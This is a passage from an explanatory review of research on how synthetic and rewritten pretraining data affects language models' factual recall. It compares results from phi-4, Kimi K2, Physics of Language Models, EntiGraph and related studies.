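| MMLU | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | +4.0 | +4.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | +2.2 | +1.8 |
| MATH, harder mathematics | +4.9 | +8.1 |
| HumanEval, programming | +12.1 | +13.3 |
| MBPP, programming | +5.0 | +7.6 |

The average over the eight benchmarks rose by 1.8 points for the first model and 3.8 for the second, so the averages alone don't show the loss of recall. Abdin and colleagues also report that models trained only on generated text made up more answers.

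The comparison changes more than the share of web text, because the generated text included sources that phi-3 never had. The TriviaQA prompt also contained only one solved example, so a model trained on long explanations may have learned an answer and still give it in the wrong form. Nobody tested this possibility by giving the models practice questions. But a gap of almost 15 points is large, and the false answers suggest that the facts were missing.

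### Putting the web back

To choose the final data mixture for phi-4, Abdin and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens each. A quarter of the tokens, from code, books, academic papers and similar sources, stayed the same. They divided the other three-quarters differently among generated text, web rewrites and filtered web pages. The scores below are relative to the mixture they chose.

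| How they filled the other three-quarters | TriviaQA | MMLU | MATH | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | −3.0 | +3.3 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Generated text and web rewrites | −3.7 | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Generated text and web pages | +6.9 | −0.6 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Equal parts of all three | +3.3 | −3.3 | −5.4 | −2.2 |

Web pages clearly helped only on TriviaQA, where the score was 10.6 points higher with them than with web rewrites. The rewrites did not help here, although they had halved the loss in the larger models. This may be because the 7-billion-parameter student models were also trained on books and papers, while the larger ones had no original text.

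This comparison does not isolate the effect of rewriting, because the rewrites and the web pages did not cover the same material. Microsoft had about 290 billion distinct tokens of rewrites and 1.3 trillion of web pages. It chose passages to rewrite partly for their reasoning, while its web pages included a separate selection on history, travel, culture and entertainment, which are common trivia subjects. Some of the 10.6 points must therefore come from the choice of pages.

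Phi-4's final training mixture was 40% generated text, 15% web rewrites, 15% web pages, 20% code, and 10% books and similar sources. Abdin and colleagues chose it over the mixtures with more generated text, which had slightly higher average scores, because they wanted to protect recall. After pretraining, phi-4 scored only 0.7 points below phi-3-medium on TriviaQA and 10.3 points above it on MMLU-Pro. A modest share of web pages seems to have restored most of the lost recall, though phi-4 also trained on about twice as many tokens as phi-3-medium.

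According to Abdin and colleagues, the gap between the chosen mixture and those heavy in generated text "largely closes" during post-training, the later stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They give no scores for this. They had just noted that the mixtures heavy in generated text were slightly ahead on average, so they most likely mean that this lead shrank, which is poor evidence that post-training restored missing facts. Phi-4's post-training data included more than 130,000 multiple-choice examples. If models trained on less generated text caught up after the same practice, part of the lead was probably familiarity with the format.

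### A low score from declining to answer

SimpleQA contains short questions with a single correct answer, mostly about obscure facts from Wikipedia. One asks for the winning margin in a 1906 by-election. The finished phi-4 scored 3.0 and the 14-billion-parameter phi-3 scored 7.6. Qwen 2.5, a model of the same size from another developer, scored 5.4.

It would be easy to conclude that phi-4 had lost more than half of its rare facts, but much of the drop comes from how it handles questions it cannot answer. Let c be the share of questions a model answers correctly and w the share it answers wrongly. It declines the rest. The SimpleQA score is the harmonic mean of c and the accuracy on attempted questions, c/(c + w), which simplifies to:

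F = 2c/(1 + c + w)

In an appendix, Abdin and colleagues describe a model that always guesses and is right 6% of the time, which gives it a score of 6%. If further training makes it decline 94% of the questions and get half of the rest right, its score falls to 5.66%, although it now answers 3% of the questions wrongly instead of 94%.

Microsoft asked phi-4 each trivia question several times and trained it to decline the ones it usually got wrong. It also trained phi-4 to decline invented, unanswerable questions, such as one about an Atlantic crossing by an unknown person. Without this training, phi-4 almost always made up an answer. The pretrained model scored higher on SimpleQA than both the finished model and Qwen, which scored 5.4.

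By the formula, a score of 3.0 means that phi-4 answered between 1.5% and 3% of the questions correctly, depending on how often it declined. It therefore gave fewer correct answers than the earlier model, but some of the earlier model's correct answers were lucky guesses. The gap between 3.0 and 7.6 is thus weak evidence of what either model learned in pretraining.

Other models show the same effect. *KoSimpleQA* (2025) introduces a Korean version of the test and also reports results on the original. On the original, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 89% of the questions and scored 3.0, the same as phi-4. Gemma 3 4B, half Llama's size, declined almost none and scored 4.2. But when Llama did answer, it was right 15.1% of the time, compared with 4.2% for Gemma.

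### Too small to remember

In *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft attributes phi-3-mini's weak TriviaQA results to its size. Microsoft writes that the model, with 3.8 billion parameters, "does not have the capacity to store too much 'factual knowledge'", and expects a search engine to make up for the weakness. Size surely limits how many facts a model can store, but Microsoft's own results show that it does not fully explain the weak scores.

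| Model | Parameters (billions) | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 | 64.0 | 68.8 |
| Phi-3-small | 7 | 58.1 | 75.7 |
| Phi-3-medium | 14 | 73.9 | 78.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 75.2 | 61.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 7 | 72.3 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 8 | 67.7 | 66.5 |

Phi-3-small has nearly twice the parameters of phi-3-mini but scored 6 points lower on TriviaQA. Mistral 7B is about the same size as phi-3-small but scored 17 points higher. Even phi-3-medium scored slightly lower than Mistral 7B, although it scored 16 points higher on MMLU.

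Elsewhere in the report, Microsoft gives a second reason. It discarded web pages containing some facts, such as the result of a particular football match, to leave more of a small model's capacity for reasoning. So the phi models' weak recall comes partly from this filtering, not only from generated text. The mixture runs for phi-4 are better evidence on this point because they compared web pages with generated text directly.

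### Rewriting that improved recall

The Chinese company Moonshot AI found that rewriting training text can raise recall. *Kimi K2* (2025), its technical report on a model with about 1 trillion parameters, describes three ways of further training an early version of the model on Wikipedia text.

| Wikipedia text | Passes through it | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76 |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.39 |
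| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.94 |

Moonshot prompted the generator to write in a range of styles and from a range of perspectives. To avoid losing details from long articles, it had the generator rewrite them one short piece at a time, with the preceding text as context, and then joined the pieces. It also checked that each rewrite had the same meaning as its source.

All three runs used the same articles, and the model with the lowest score had gone through every article ten times, so neither the choice of topics nor a lack of exposure can explain the differences. New wording added 3.6 points, and using ten wordings instead of one added another 1.6. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The 3.6-point gain is therefore convincing, but the 1.6-point gain could be partly chance.

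Moonshot does not list its rephrasing styles or report the score before this training, so it is unclear how much ten passes through the original text had helped. If the styles included questions and answers, some of the gain could come from learning the test format. The generator may also have added a few facts, though probably not many of the obscure kind that SimpleQA covers. Most likely, the model stored the facts more firmly or could retrieve them more easily. Controlled studies using facts about invented people separate these two possibilities better than any public test can.

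### What rewriting leaves out

In *AFCS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent measured how many facts remain after rewriting. They had a generator rewrite 6.7 million Wikipedia articles with the four style prompts of Maini and colleagues, and separately with the five Nemotron-CC prompts. They then gave another model a list of facts from each article and all its rewrites, and asked which facts a reader could recover exactly from the rewrites.

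The last column of the table shows the paper's own method, which extracts individual facts from an article and then has the generator write a passage or a question about each one.

| Facts in the article | Four style prompts | Nemotron-CC prompts | One fact at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 82.2% | 83.5% | 90.3% |
| 20–99 | 82.6% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 100 or more | 61.2% | 66.5% | 82.5% |
| All articles | 73.0% | 77.0% | 85.1% |

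Even with four styles to choose from, a reader could not recover 27% of the facts, or 39% in the articles with the most facts. The standard was strict enough that a full date reduced to a year counted as lost. People checked 100 of the model's judgements and agreed with 96.

Whether a rewrite preserved a fact depended much more on the number of facts in the article than on the type of fact. Wang and colleagues inspected 200 missing facts and found many items from lists and tables, minor people and places, and exact dates, but the rewrites preserved these types about as often as facts in general. With the four style prompts, for instance, the rewrites kept 72.9% of list and table facts and 73.0% of all facts. Lists, tables and numbers supplied about two-thirds of all the facts, so they would make up most of the losses even if the generator dropped facts at random.

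The researchers then continued pretraining two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on 20 billion tokens of each kind of text. They tested the models on SimpleQA and PopQA, a recall test that includes many little-known subjects.

| Text for continued pretraining | SimpleQA, 7B | PopQA, 7B | SimpleQA, 32B | PopQA, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 23.1 | 5.9 | 29.2 |
| Original articles | 3.9 | 25.2 | 7.0 | 32.0 |
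| Four style prompts | 4.0 | 25.7 | 7.1 | 32.5 |
| Nemotron-CC prompts | 4.0 | 26.4 | 6.8 | 33.0 |
| One fact at a time | 5.6 | 29.8 | 9.1 | 37.2 |

The ordinary rewrites did little better than the original articles, which seems to contradict Moonshot's result. One difference is the amount of repetition. English Wikipedia has about 9 billion tokens, according to *It's All Training* (2026), so these models went through the original articles only about twice. Moonshot's models went through the originals ten times, and by then more repetition of the same wording may have taught them little.

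Writing about one fact at a time worked much better than the ordinary prompts did. Practice with questions does not explain the difference, because both sets of ordinary prompts also produce questions and answers. When Wang and colleagues trained the smaller model only on questions about the extracted facts, its PopQA score rose to 27.0, less than the 29.8 it reached with a mixture of questions, summaries and other prose.

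The range of facts did matter. When the researchers dropped half the facts and used the freed tokens for more questions about the other half, the model's PopQA score fell from 27.0 to 24.8. The model had started at 23.1, so halving the facts removed more than half of the gain.

The gains were largest for obscure subjects. For subjects whose pages had 100 to 1,000 views a month, the smaller model's score rose from 11.6% to 14.7% with the four styles and to 20.6% with the fact-by-fact method. For pages with more than 10,000 monthly views, scores stayed around 50%, presumably because those facts already appeared many times in the model's training data.

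Wang and colleagues also sampled 64 answers to each question in a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. Before the extra training, the smaller model gave a correct answer at least once for 29.6% of the questions, though its single best answer was right for only 4.0%. The four styles raised the first figure to 34.5%, and the fact-by-fact method raised it to 37.5%. If training had only made stored facts easier to produce at the first attempt, the share correct within 64 attempts should have barely changed. The rise suggests that the model stored more facts, but some of the successes must be luck, because a model that has learned only the right decade will often guess the right year in 64 attempts.

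Even so, the model recalled only a small part of what it had trained on. Its Wikipedia articles contained the answers to at least 555 of the 1,000 questions, but with the best training text its first answer was right for only 62.

### How rewriting can help and replacement can hurt

The results from Microsoft and Moonshot are compatible because a recall score depends on two things. Let s be the share of the tested facts that appear in the training text, and m the share of those that the student can produce when asked. The share it can retrieve, k in the earlier formula, is then:

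k = s × m

Moonshot's runs all used the same articles. Moonshot handled long texts carefully, which kept s high, and rewriting raised m. Microsoft replaced web pages with text on a narrower range of subjects, which lowered s. A fact that appears on a few obscure pages is unlikely to end up in a generated textbook, and if the textbook omits it, training on the textbook 20 times will not teach it to the model.

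Some made-up numbers show how the two effects combine. They borrow only the 73% survival rate from Wang and colleagues.

| Training text | s | m | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.80 | 0.50 | 40% |
| Web pages and rewrites of them | 0.80 | 0.60 | 48% |
| Rewrites alone | 0.58 | 0.60 | 35% |
| Textbooks written from a list of topics | 0.40 | 0.60 | 24% |

In this example, the same improvement in m helps when the rewrites are added to the pages but is too small when they replace them. If 73% of the facts survive rewriting, m has to rise by 37% to make up for the loss. In articles dense with facts, 61% survive, and m has to rise by 63%.

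The ordinary rewrites in the Tencent experiment left out about a quarter of the facts. This may be why they only matched the original articles, even though the model may have learned the remaining facts better. The calculation is rough because the model had probably learned many of the facts in earlier training, and leaving a fact out of a rewrite does not remove it from the weights.

A low s would also explain why the student that Niklaus and colleagues trained on Cosmopedia did so badly on TriviaQA.

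### Recall in models trained mostly on generated text

Work since 2025 shows that models trained on a large share of generated text can still recall facts well. In *Active Reading*, a method from 2025, a model proposes its own ways of studying a document, such as paraphrasing it, quizzing itself, drawing analogies or linking it to other knowledge, and the text this produces is used for training. *It's All Training* reports that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens of such text generated from Wikipedia, beat much larger models on recall tests.

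In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), the benefit of plain paraphrases and generated questions levelled off as their number grew, while the more varied material kept raising accuracy up to 4 billion words. But when the researchers enlarged the set of source documents 4 or 16 times, recall of facts from the original documents fell substantially. They recovered it by raising the learning rate and mixing in more ordinary pretraining text, without extra training on the facts themselves. So a student's recall of a fact depends partly on the rest of its training, which the simple formula for k does not account for.

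The French company PleIAs went further and trained models only on generated text. For *It's All Training*, generators wrote questions, reasoning and answers, along with other tasks, from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, most of which Wikipedia's editors list as vital. The resulting models made few false statements about those articles' subjects for the amount of training they had, but they did much worse than similar models on benchmarks that reward broad knowledge of the web, including ARC-Challenge. A high m and a low s would produce this pattern.

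A low rate of false statements doesn't show high recall, because a model will make fewer of them if it leaves out facts it can't recall. PleIAs's training could encourage this, since about a fifth of its questions called for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer. The same behavior lowered phi-4's score on SimpleQA.

PleIAs also trained two models with 600 million parameters on ordinary text, one on Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs, with the same amount of computation. It then trained them on conversations and about 40,000 multiple-choice questions. The model trained on generated text still led by 11 to 14 points on open-ended tasks and by 16 to 17 on multiple choice. PleIAs concludes that format does not fully explain the advantage. But the two models trained on ordinary text still scored no better than guessing on MMLU after this training, so they may not have learned the multiple-choice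 format well enough for a fair comparison.

### Skills that recall tests miss

Skill at solving problems is different from both factual knowledge and familiarity with a test's format, and it can improve while recall gets worse. A fall in recall therefore does not show that gains on other tests come only from familiarity with those tests. After pretraining, phi-4 scored 7.8 points higher than phi-3-medium on HumanEval, and a model cannot write a working program just by knowing how the question is laid out. Phi-4 was also 8.9 points ahead on MATH, and it did well on a mathematics contest held after Microsoft had collected the model's training data.

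Wang and colleagues report large gains in arithmetic and reading without similar gains in factual recall. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of selected general training data from the OLMo 3 project, its score rose from 38.4 to 79.5 on GSM8K and from 40.5 to 66.5 on the reading test DROP. Its TriviaQA score fell from 62.4 to 61.0, and its SimpleQA and PopQA scores barely changed. New facts of the kind measured by these last three tests cannot explain the gains on GSM8K and DROP, but the model may well have learned methods for arithmetic and reading. When the researchers replaced 5 billion of the tokens with their fact-by-fact text, TriviaQA recovered to 63.0 and GSM8K stayed at 79.1.

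A model can also do much worse on a science test with little loss of factual recall. PleIAs retrained its 600-million-parameter model on the same questions and answers but without the written-out reasoning. Factual recall fell by only half a point on average, while the score on a test of nuclear science fell by 10 points. Because both versions had the same facts to learn from, much of the drop was probably due to less practice in using them.

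## Experiments with facts the model could not have known

A model that answers a trivia question correctly may have learned the answer from a rewrite, the original page or many other pages. Researchers can remove this uncertainty by training on facts the model could not have seen before, such as the birthdays of invented people or news from after its earlier training ended. A right answer must then come from the new training text or a good guess. Researchers can also test separately whether the model has memorised a sentence and whether it can answer a question about it.

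### A hundred thousand invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. A program turned these facts into six-sentence biographies of about 73 tokens, choosing each sentence from around 50 templates. The experiment then had three steps:

1. Train a small model, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on all the biographies and nothing else.
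2. Train it further on six questions and answers about each of 50,000 people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"
3. Ask the same six questions about the other 50,000 people and count only exact answers.

The people in the test had appeared in the training data only in biographies. The practice questions were about other people but had the same wording as the test questions, so an unfamiliar format cannot explain a wrong answer.

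| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about held-out people |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One, with the facts in random order | 4.4% |
| Five with different wording, in the same order | 41% |
| Five with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

The runs used the same facts and differed only in the variety of the text. They were equally long, so the model saw each person's facts about 540 times whether it trained on one biography of that person or five.

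The model trained on one biography per person had memorised the text. When reading a biography, it predicted the first token of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time. After the practice questions, it could also answer almost every question about the 50,000 people in the practice set. But its accuracy on everyone else was only 9.7%, and a model with 682 million parameters, trained for 1,350 passes through the biographies, also failed. More than half of the 9.7% came from birth dates, which the model got right for 33% of people. In these biographies, the birth date was always the first fact after the name.

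### Where the model stores a fact

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why the models could not retrieve the other facts. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a fact from a model's internal activations, while the model itself stays almost unchanged. They fed biographies to each model and placed probes just before each of the six facts.

In the model trained on one biography per person, the probe for the employer had an accuracy of about 2% until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In the model trained on five varied biographies per person, the probes were nearly perfect from the first position, where the model had read the person's name but none of the facts.

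The first model had apparently tied the employer to the text before it, learning something like "the person born on this date, in this city, who studied at this university, worked for Meta". A question contains only the name, which was not enough for the model to recall the employer. When the order of the facts varies, the name is the one cue that always comes before them, so the model learns to connect each fact to the name. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried probes on the name alone, and their accuracy closely followed the models' scores on the questions.

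The same could happen with the blog post about Tarnsby. A model could store the date of the bridge by learning that "1887" comes after "Ada Renwick built it" in that post, and still fail to retrieve it when asked when the bridge was built.

These results support the idea that rewritten text helps models retrieve facts. In the earlier formula k = s × m, s was 1 because the training text contained every tested fact. Varied text raised m, the share of those facts that the model could produce, from about 0.1 to 0.97.

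A model can also store a fact but be able to recall it in only one direction. In a later part of the series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) report that models almost never succeed at inverse search, such as identifying a person from facts about them, even when the models have stored those facts perfectly. Rewrites that always put the person's name before the facts would presumably not help with such questions.

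### Questions during pretraining and afterwards

The model's accuracy depended on when it saw the practice questions. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed them with the biographies from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about held-out people, although each person had only one biography. When the same questions came after the biographies, it correctly answered 9.7%.

In the mixed runs, the model first learned the answers about the people in the practice set, then connected those answers to their biographies, and only later could answer questions about everyone else. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a pupil who prepares for a test from past exam papers. About 80% of the training text was questions and answers, far more than in ordinary pretraining, and the model scored lower when that share was smaller.

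This makes it harder to separate format from knowledge in the experiments on web text. If question-answer rewrites work as the questions did here, they may also change how the student stores facts from pages without such rewrites. The student would then really be able to use more of what it had read.

The result also helps interpret the experiments that gave finished models equal practice before testing them. Practice after pretraining did not make the badly stored biographies retrievable, so if such practice closes the gap between two models, the weaker one probably did not have this kind of storage problem. Unfamiliarity with the format is then the more likely cause of the gap.

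### Help from other people's biographies

A web crawl describes well-known people in many ways, while obscure people may appear on only one page. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 invented people, whom they called celebrities, with five varied biographies each. The original people still had one biography each, with the facts in random order. All the practice questions were about the celebrities.

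Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies had not changed. When a language model wrote the biographies in more natural prose, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. The trained model had learned from the celebrities to connect facts with names, and it apparently did the same for everyone.

The added text helped only when it was similar to the rest. Ordinary books and Wikipedia articles did not help, and the celebrity biographies helped less when the other biographies kept their facts in a fixed order. Even so, this result weakens the case for rewriting everything, because a model trained on the varied text of the web may already store many facts in a form it can retrieve, including facts it has seen in only one wording.

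Allen-Zhu and Li nevertheless advise developers to rewrite rare but important text before pretraining, and say the model that does the rewriting can be small because it does not need to know the facts. Simple changes also helped. Translating the biographies into French, for example, raised accuracy to about 40%.

### Books the model had not learned

Invented biographies are simple, and the models in those experiments were trained on nothing else. EntiGraph, a method for teaching an existing model the contents of a small collection of documents, is closer to practice. Yang, Band and colleagues introduced it in *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024), and Yang's doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), describes it more fully.

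The source text was 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, from QuALITY, a reading comprehension benchmark. Its four-choice questions normally come with the text. Yang removed the text and added the title and author to each of the 4,609 questions, so that they tested recall instead of reading. The student model, Llama 3 8B, scored 39.5% before any extra training. GPT-4 scored 51.3% without the article and 86.1% with it in the prompt, so it had learned little about these texts in its training.

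EntiGraph's generator, a version of GPT-4, first lists the people, places, ideas and other entities in a document. With the document still in the prompt, it then writes about how two or three of them are related, and repeats this for many pairs and triples. For the Tarnsby post, one pair might be the bridge and the railway station, and the generator would write that Ada Renwick built both.

Yang generated 455 million tokens in this way, about 350 times as many as in the source, and trained the student on them twice. The student's accuracy rose to 56.2%. Each doubling of the number of tokens added about the same number of points.

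Training on the original documents left the student slightly worse than before. Yang suggests that heavy training on a narrow set of texts may have damaged its general English, or that the facts appeared in too few forms. Paraphrases helped only a little. Yang had the generator rewrite the documents repeatedly at three levels of difficulty, but stopped at 38 million tokens because scores were rising much more slowly than with EntiGraph. The effect of training on 455 million tokens of paraphrases is therefore unknown.

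The share of questions the student answered from knowledge rose from about 19% to 42%, according to the earlier formula for four-choice tests. Three findings help explain this gain.

Practice with the test format is an unlikely cause. EntiGraph text is prose about entities, while the test is multiple-choice. Yang also left question-answer rewrites out of the paraphrases because they would have been practice for the task. Every model's prompt included five solved examples. The gain also appeared in a different task, when Yang trained the models to follow instructions and then asked them to summarize the articles from memory. When Yang asked for longer summaries, the model trained on the original documents mostly added false claims, while the EntiGraph model added more of the important true claims.

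The generator's own knowledge is also an unlikely cause. The student scored higher than GPT-4 did from memory, so it must have learned things from the articles that GPT-4 did not know. Yang also repeated the experiment using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is about as capable as the student, as the generator. Scores were lower, but they rose at the same rate, and at 334 million tokens they were above GPT-4's.

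EntiGraph's text differed from the paraphrases more in content than in wording, so more varied wording does not explain its advantage very well. Paraphrases keep the connections that the source makes, while EntiGraph adds others. Yang measured what share of the four-token sequences in the generated text also appeared in the source. It was 3.7% for EntiGraph and 3.0% for the paraphrases, so the wording of both was mostly new. For eight-token sequences, EntiGraph had less overlap, at 0.2% compared with 0.5%.

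### Facts that the source only implies

Yang offers a mathematical model of how those added connections could help. It treats the source as a list of related pairs and assumes that a student memorises exactly the pairs it reads. If a book relates A to B and B to C, the student learns those two relations but not the one between A and C. A generator that can see the whole book can follow the chain and write the missing relation down. Accuracy after the generator has tried t randomly chosen pairs is then roughly

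accuracy(t) = p + C(1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − a_k)^t)

Here p is the share of all possible pairs that appear directly in the source, and C is how much the remaining pairs can add. The sum runs over groups of pairs that new text supplies at different speeds, where μ(k) is the share of pairs in group k and a_k is the speed for that group. Accuracy rises linearly at first, then with the logarithm of t, and finally levels off.

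The curve fits the scores closely up to 455 million tokens. This supports the explanation only modestly, because a sum of several exponentials can fit many smooth curves and the scores had not yet levelled off. If the explanation is right, EntiGraph both makes stored facts retrievable and states facts that the source only implies, which a student would otherwise have to work out while answering.

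The generator can also make things up. The researchers checked 150 generated sentences by hand and judged 53% to be subjective. The source supported 94% of the rest. Yang warns that errors might be more common with harder material, such as research papers.

A second test, on transcripts of 15 online lectures, gave a smaller gain, from 48.3% to 53.9%. Here format did cause trouble, because the exam questions could have several right answers and models trained on only a few million generated tokens often answered in a form the scoring program could not parse. Yang therefore reported only models with fewer than 5% unparseable answers. Only one model trained on paraphrases met that limit, so the comparison with EntiGraph on these lectures is weak.

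### Practice and content in clinical guidelines

Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, used 178 official guidelines for diagnosing and treating particular conditions in Brazil's public health system. The guidelines are public, but the student model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, had learned little of their content. Four generators rewrote all 178 as paraphrases and as encyclopedic articles, and wrote questions and answers for only 89 of them.

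The researchers tested the student on both halves, without the guidelines in the prompt. One test had 890 open questions, such as what dose is recommended for a child, and another language model judged the answers. The other had 1,780 statements to mark true or false, and the false ones contained a changed detail, such as a dose. The question-answer text resembled the open test but contained no practice at true-or-false judgements. In some runs, the researchers added that practice through reinforcement learning on the 890 statements about the half with question-answer text.

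| Training | Open questions, half with question-answer text | Open questions, other half | True or false, half with question-answer text | True or false, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | 27.9 | 61.1 | 59.4 |
| True-or-false practice only | 31.5 | 29.4 | 68.7 | 64.2 |
| Generated text | 91.0 | 86.3 | 70.9 | 71.1 |
| Generated text, then true-or-false practice | 88.8 | 85.4 | 90.4 | 83.9 |

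On open questions, the generated text raised the score by 60.2 points for the half with question-answer text and by 58.4 points for the other half. With about 445 questions in each half, the 1.8-point difference could easily be chance. Turning the particular facts into questions therefore added little to what the student learned from prose.

This comparison alone cannot rule out a benefit from general practice, because questions about the first half also taught the student how to answer questions about the second. Abonizio and colleagues also trained a student on paraphrases and encyclopedic articles, without question-answer text. It scored 83.8% on open questions about the second half, compared with 86.3% when the training included questions about the first half, so prose alone produced about 56 points of the 58-point gain.

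The student model could already handle the format of such questions, because its developers had trained it to follow instructions. When the researchers gave the original model relevant passages from the guidelines, it scored 86.7%, so it had lacked the content. A student that has only been pretrained might need more practice with the format.

On the true-or-false questions, by contrast, practice raised the score on the second half by 4.8 points when the student had not read the generated text and by 12.8 points when it had. This kind of pattern is expected because the score depends on the product of k, the share of answers the student can retrieve, and f, the share of those it can express in the test's format. With two choices, the product is twice the score, written as a fraction, minus 1. Practice multiplied the product by about 1.5 without the generated text (from 0.19 to 0.28) and by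 about 1.6 with it (from 0.42 to 0.68).

But some of the 12.8 points may have come from correcting a problem that training on the generated text had caused. Given relevant passages, the original model marked 90.0% of the statements correctly, while the student trained on the generated text marked only 73.9% correctly. That student also called 59% of the statements true, although half were false. Training on text that mostly states facts had apparently made it answer "true" too often, and the practice corrected this. A student can therefore learn the facts but do worse on one type of test of them.

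The style of the prose also mattered. With one generator, training on encyclopedic articles gave 60.9% on open questions, while training on paraphrases gave 52.4%. Using four generators instead of one raised the score for all styles combined from 66.3% to 86.3%. Abonizio and colleagues credit the variety of the generators, but the four also produced about four times as much text. The generators' own knowledge is not essential. Text written by the original student raised its score from 27.9% to 50.1%, even though its rewrites were short and left out many details.

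The experiment by Abonizio and colleagues shows that a model can learn new facts from rewritten prose and use them to answer questions it had not been prepared for. It does not show how much the rewriting helped, because they did not train a student on the original guidelines.

### Invented creatures and later news

*ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) tests whether generated text carries new facts at all. The main motivation was privacy. A hospital, for example, might want to release generated notes in place of real ones, but these would be of little use if they had the style of the originals but not the medical content.

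The benchmark has two collections, each with about 200,000 training documents. One describes invented creatures, including their names, types, sizes and abilities. The other contains news from after the models' training ended. The main questions cover facts that appear in at least about 200 documents.

Liu and colleagues train a generator, a copy of Gemma 3, on the collection and then sample new documents from it, instead of having it rewrite documents one at a time. The facts therefore have to pass through the generator's weights. The student starts from the same version of Gemma 3, which rules out help from a more knowledgeable model. It trains on documents, without a set of practice questions, and then gives short answers to questions after seeing a few solved examples.

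| Training text | Creatures, 1 billion parameters | Creatures, 4 billion | News, 1 billion | News, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 14.1 |
| Original documents | 88.2 | 96.4 | 51.3 | 70.4 |
| Generated documents | 86.3 | 92.5 | 53.0 | 65.5 |
| Generated with weak privacy protection | 6.9 | 13.7 | 13.7 | 20.6 |

Unlike the varied biographies and the EntiGraph text, the generated documents gave no clear advantage over the originals, though they contained most of the facts. The originals already stated each fact in many documents, so new wording may have added little.

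Facts that appeared in a single document were almost entirely lost. The larger student correctly answered 5.0% of the questions about them after training on the original documents, 2.1% after training on generated ones, and 0.9% with no training. A generator can copy a rare fact from a document in its prompt, but it usually cannot recall one from its weights.

In the privacy runs, the student trained on text with the right style but few of the facts, because the protection limits and blurs each document's influence on the generator. With a stricter setting than the one in the table, the larger student's score on the creatures fell from 92.5% to 3.9%, while a standard measure of how closely the generated collection resembled the original fell only from 0.83 to 0.73. Familiarity with the documents' style barely helped on questions about new facts. The result also adds to the doubts about the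 similarity scores that Maini and colleagues relied on.

### Paraphrases of recent news

*PASTA* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) combines paraphrases with many practice questions. The study used 128 Japanese entertainment articles published between May and July 2024, with the long ones shortened to about 500 characters. The model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose original training data ended in December 2023. Before training on the articles, it could answer 2% of questions about them.

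A generator wrote 200 paraphrases of each article and 50 questions with answers. The student trained first on the paraphrases and then on the questions and answers. In a final stage, called direct preference optimisation, it learned to prefer the correct answers to its own. The researchers repeated these three stages for several rounds and tested the student after each round on 100 newly generated questions. The table gives the best result from any round.

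| Training in each round | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 0.26 |
| Questions and preference stage, no paraphrases | 0.32 |
| Paraphrases and questions, no preference stage | 0.46 |
| All three stages | 0.68 |
| All three, with a tenth of the paraphrases | 0.63 |
| All three, with a tenth of the questions | 0.49 |
| All three, with ten times the questions | 0.82 |

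Each score has a standard error of 4 or 5 points, and all of them are somewhat too high because they come from the best round. The largest differences are still clear. Training on practice questions without paraphrases worked poorly, even though the questions were about the right articles, so the student needed training on the facts in prose as well.

Yamamoto and Kawahara conclude that the number of questions matters more than the number of paraphrases. Their test is biased towards this conclusion, because they used the same kind of prompt to generate the training and test questions from the same articles. A 500-character article contains a limited number of facts, so with 500 training questions per article, many test questions must have been close to ones the student model had already trained on. A test on articles with no training questions, like the second half of the clinical guidelines,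 would have avoided this problem.

Some of the improvement also came from the style of the answers. In one published example, the student had to name three songs that topped a music chart in Thailand. Before the preference stage, it named all three correctly but added a false claim that one had been first for six weeks, and the judge marked the answer wrong. After the preference stage, it named only the three songs.

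### From small collections to the web

These experiments show that rewriting can make facts retrievable, but they use far more repetition than would be practical for the whole web. The student in Yang's main experiment trained on about 700 generated tokens for every token of the books, counting both passes. The figure was about 39 for the clinical guidelines. At Yang's ratio of 350 generated tokens per source token, one trillion tokens of web pages would become 350 trillion.

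Heavy repetition may also cause the rote memorisation that varied wording prevents. A small model that reads the same biography 540 times can learn it word for word, including the order of its sentences. A large model that reads a web page once or twice will rarely memorise it that way. It may more often fail to store a fact at all, as seems to have happened with the facts that Liu and colleagues placed in a single document. Reworded versions of a page could still help, but partly by giving the model more chances to learn the fact, which repeating the original page would also do.

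The effect persists in larger models. Allen-Zhu and Li note that another group confirmed their results with a pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Llama 3 8B had trained on a huge variety of web text before Yang's experiment, yet it gained nothing from the original books and a lot from text about their entities. However, Moonshot gained only about 5 points by rewriting Wikipedia for Kimi K2, compared with 87 for the biographies. Kimi K2 was much larger, and its training data probably already contained many of the facts in other wordings.

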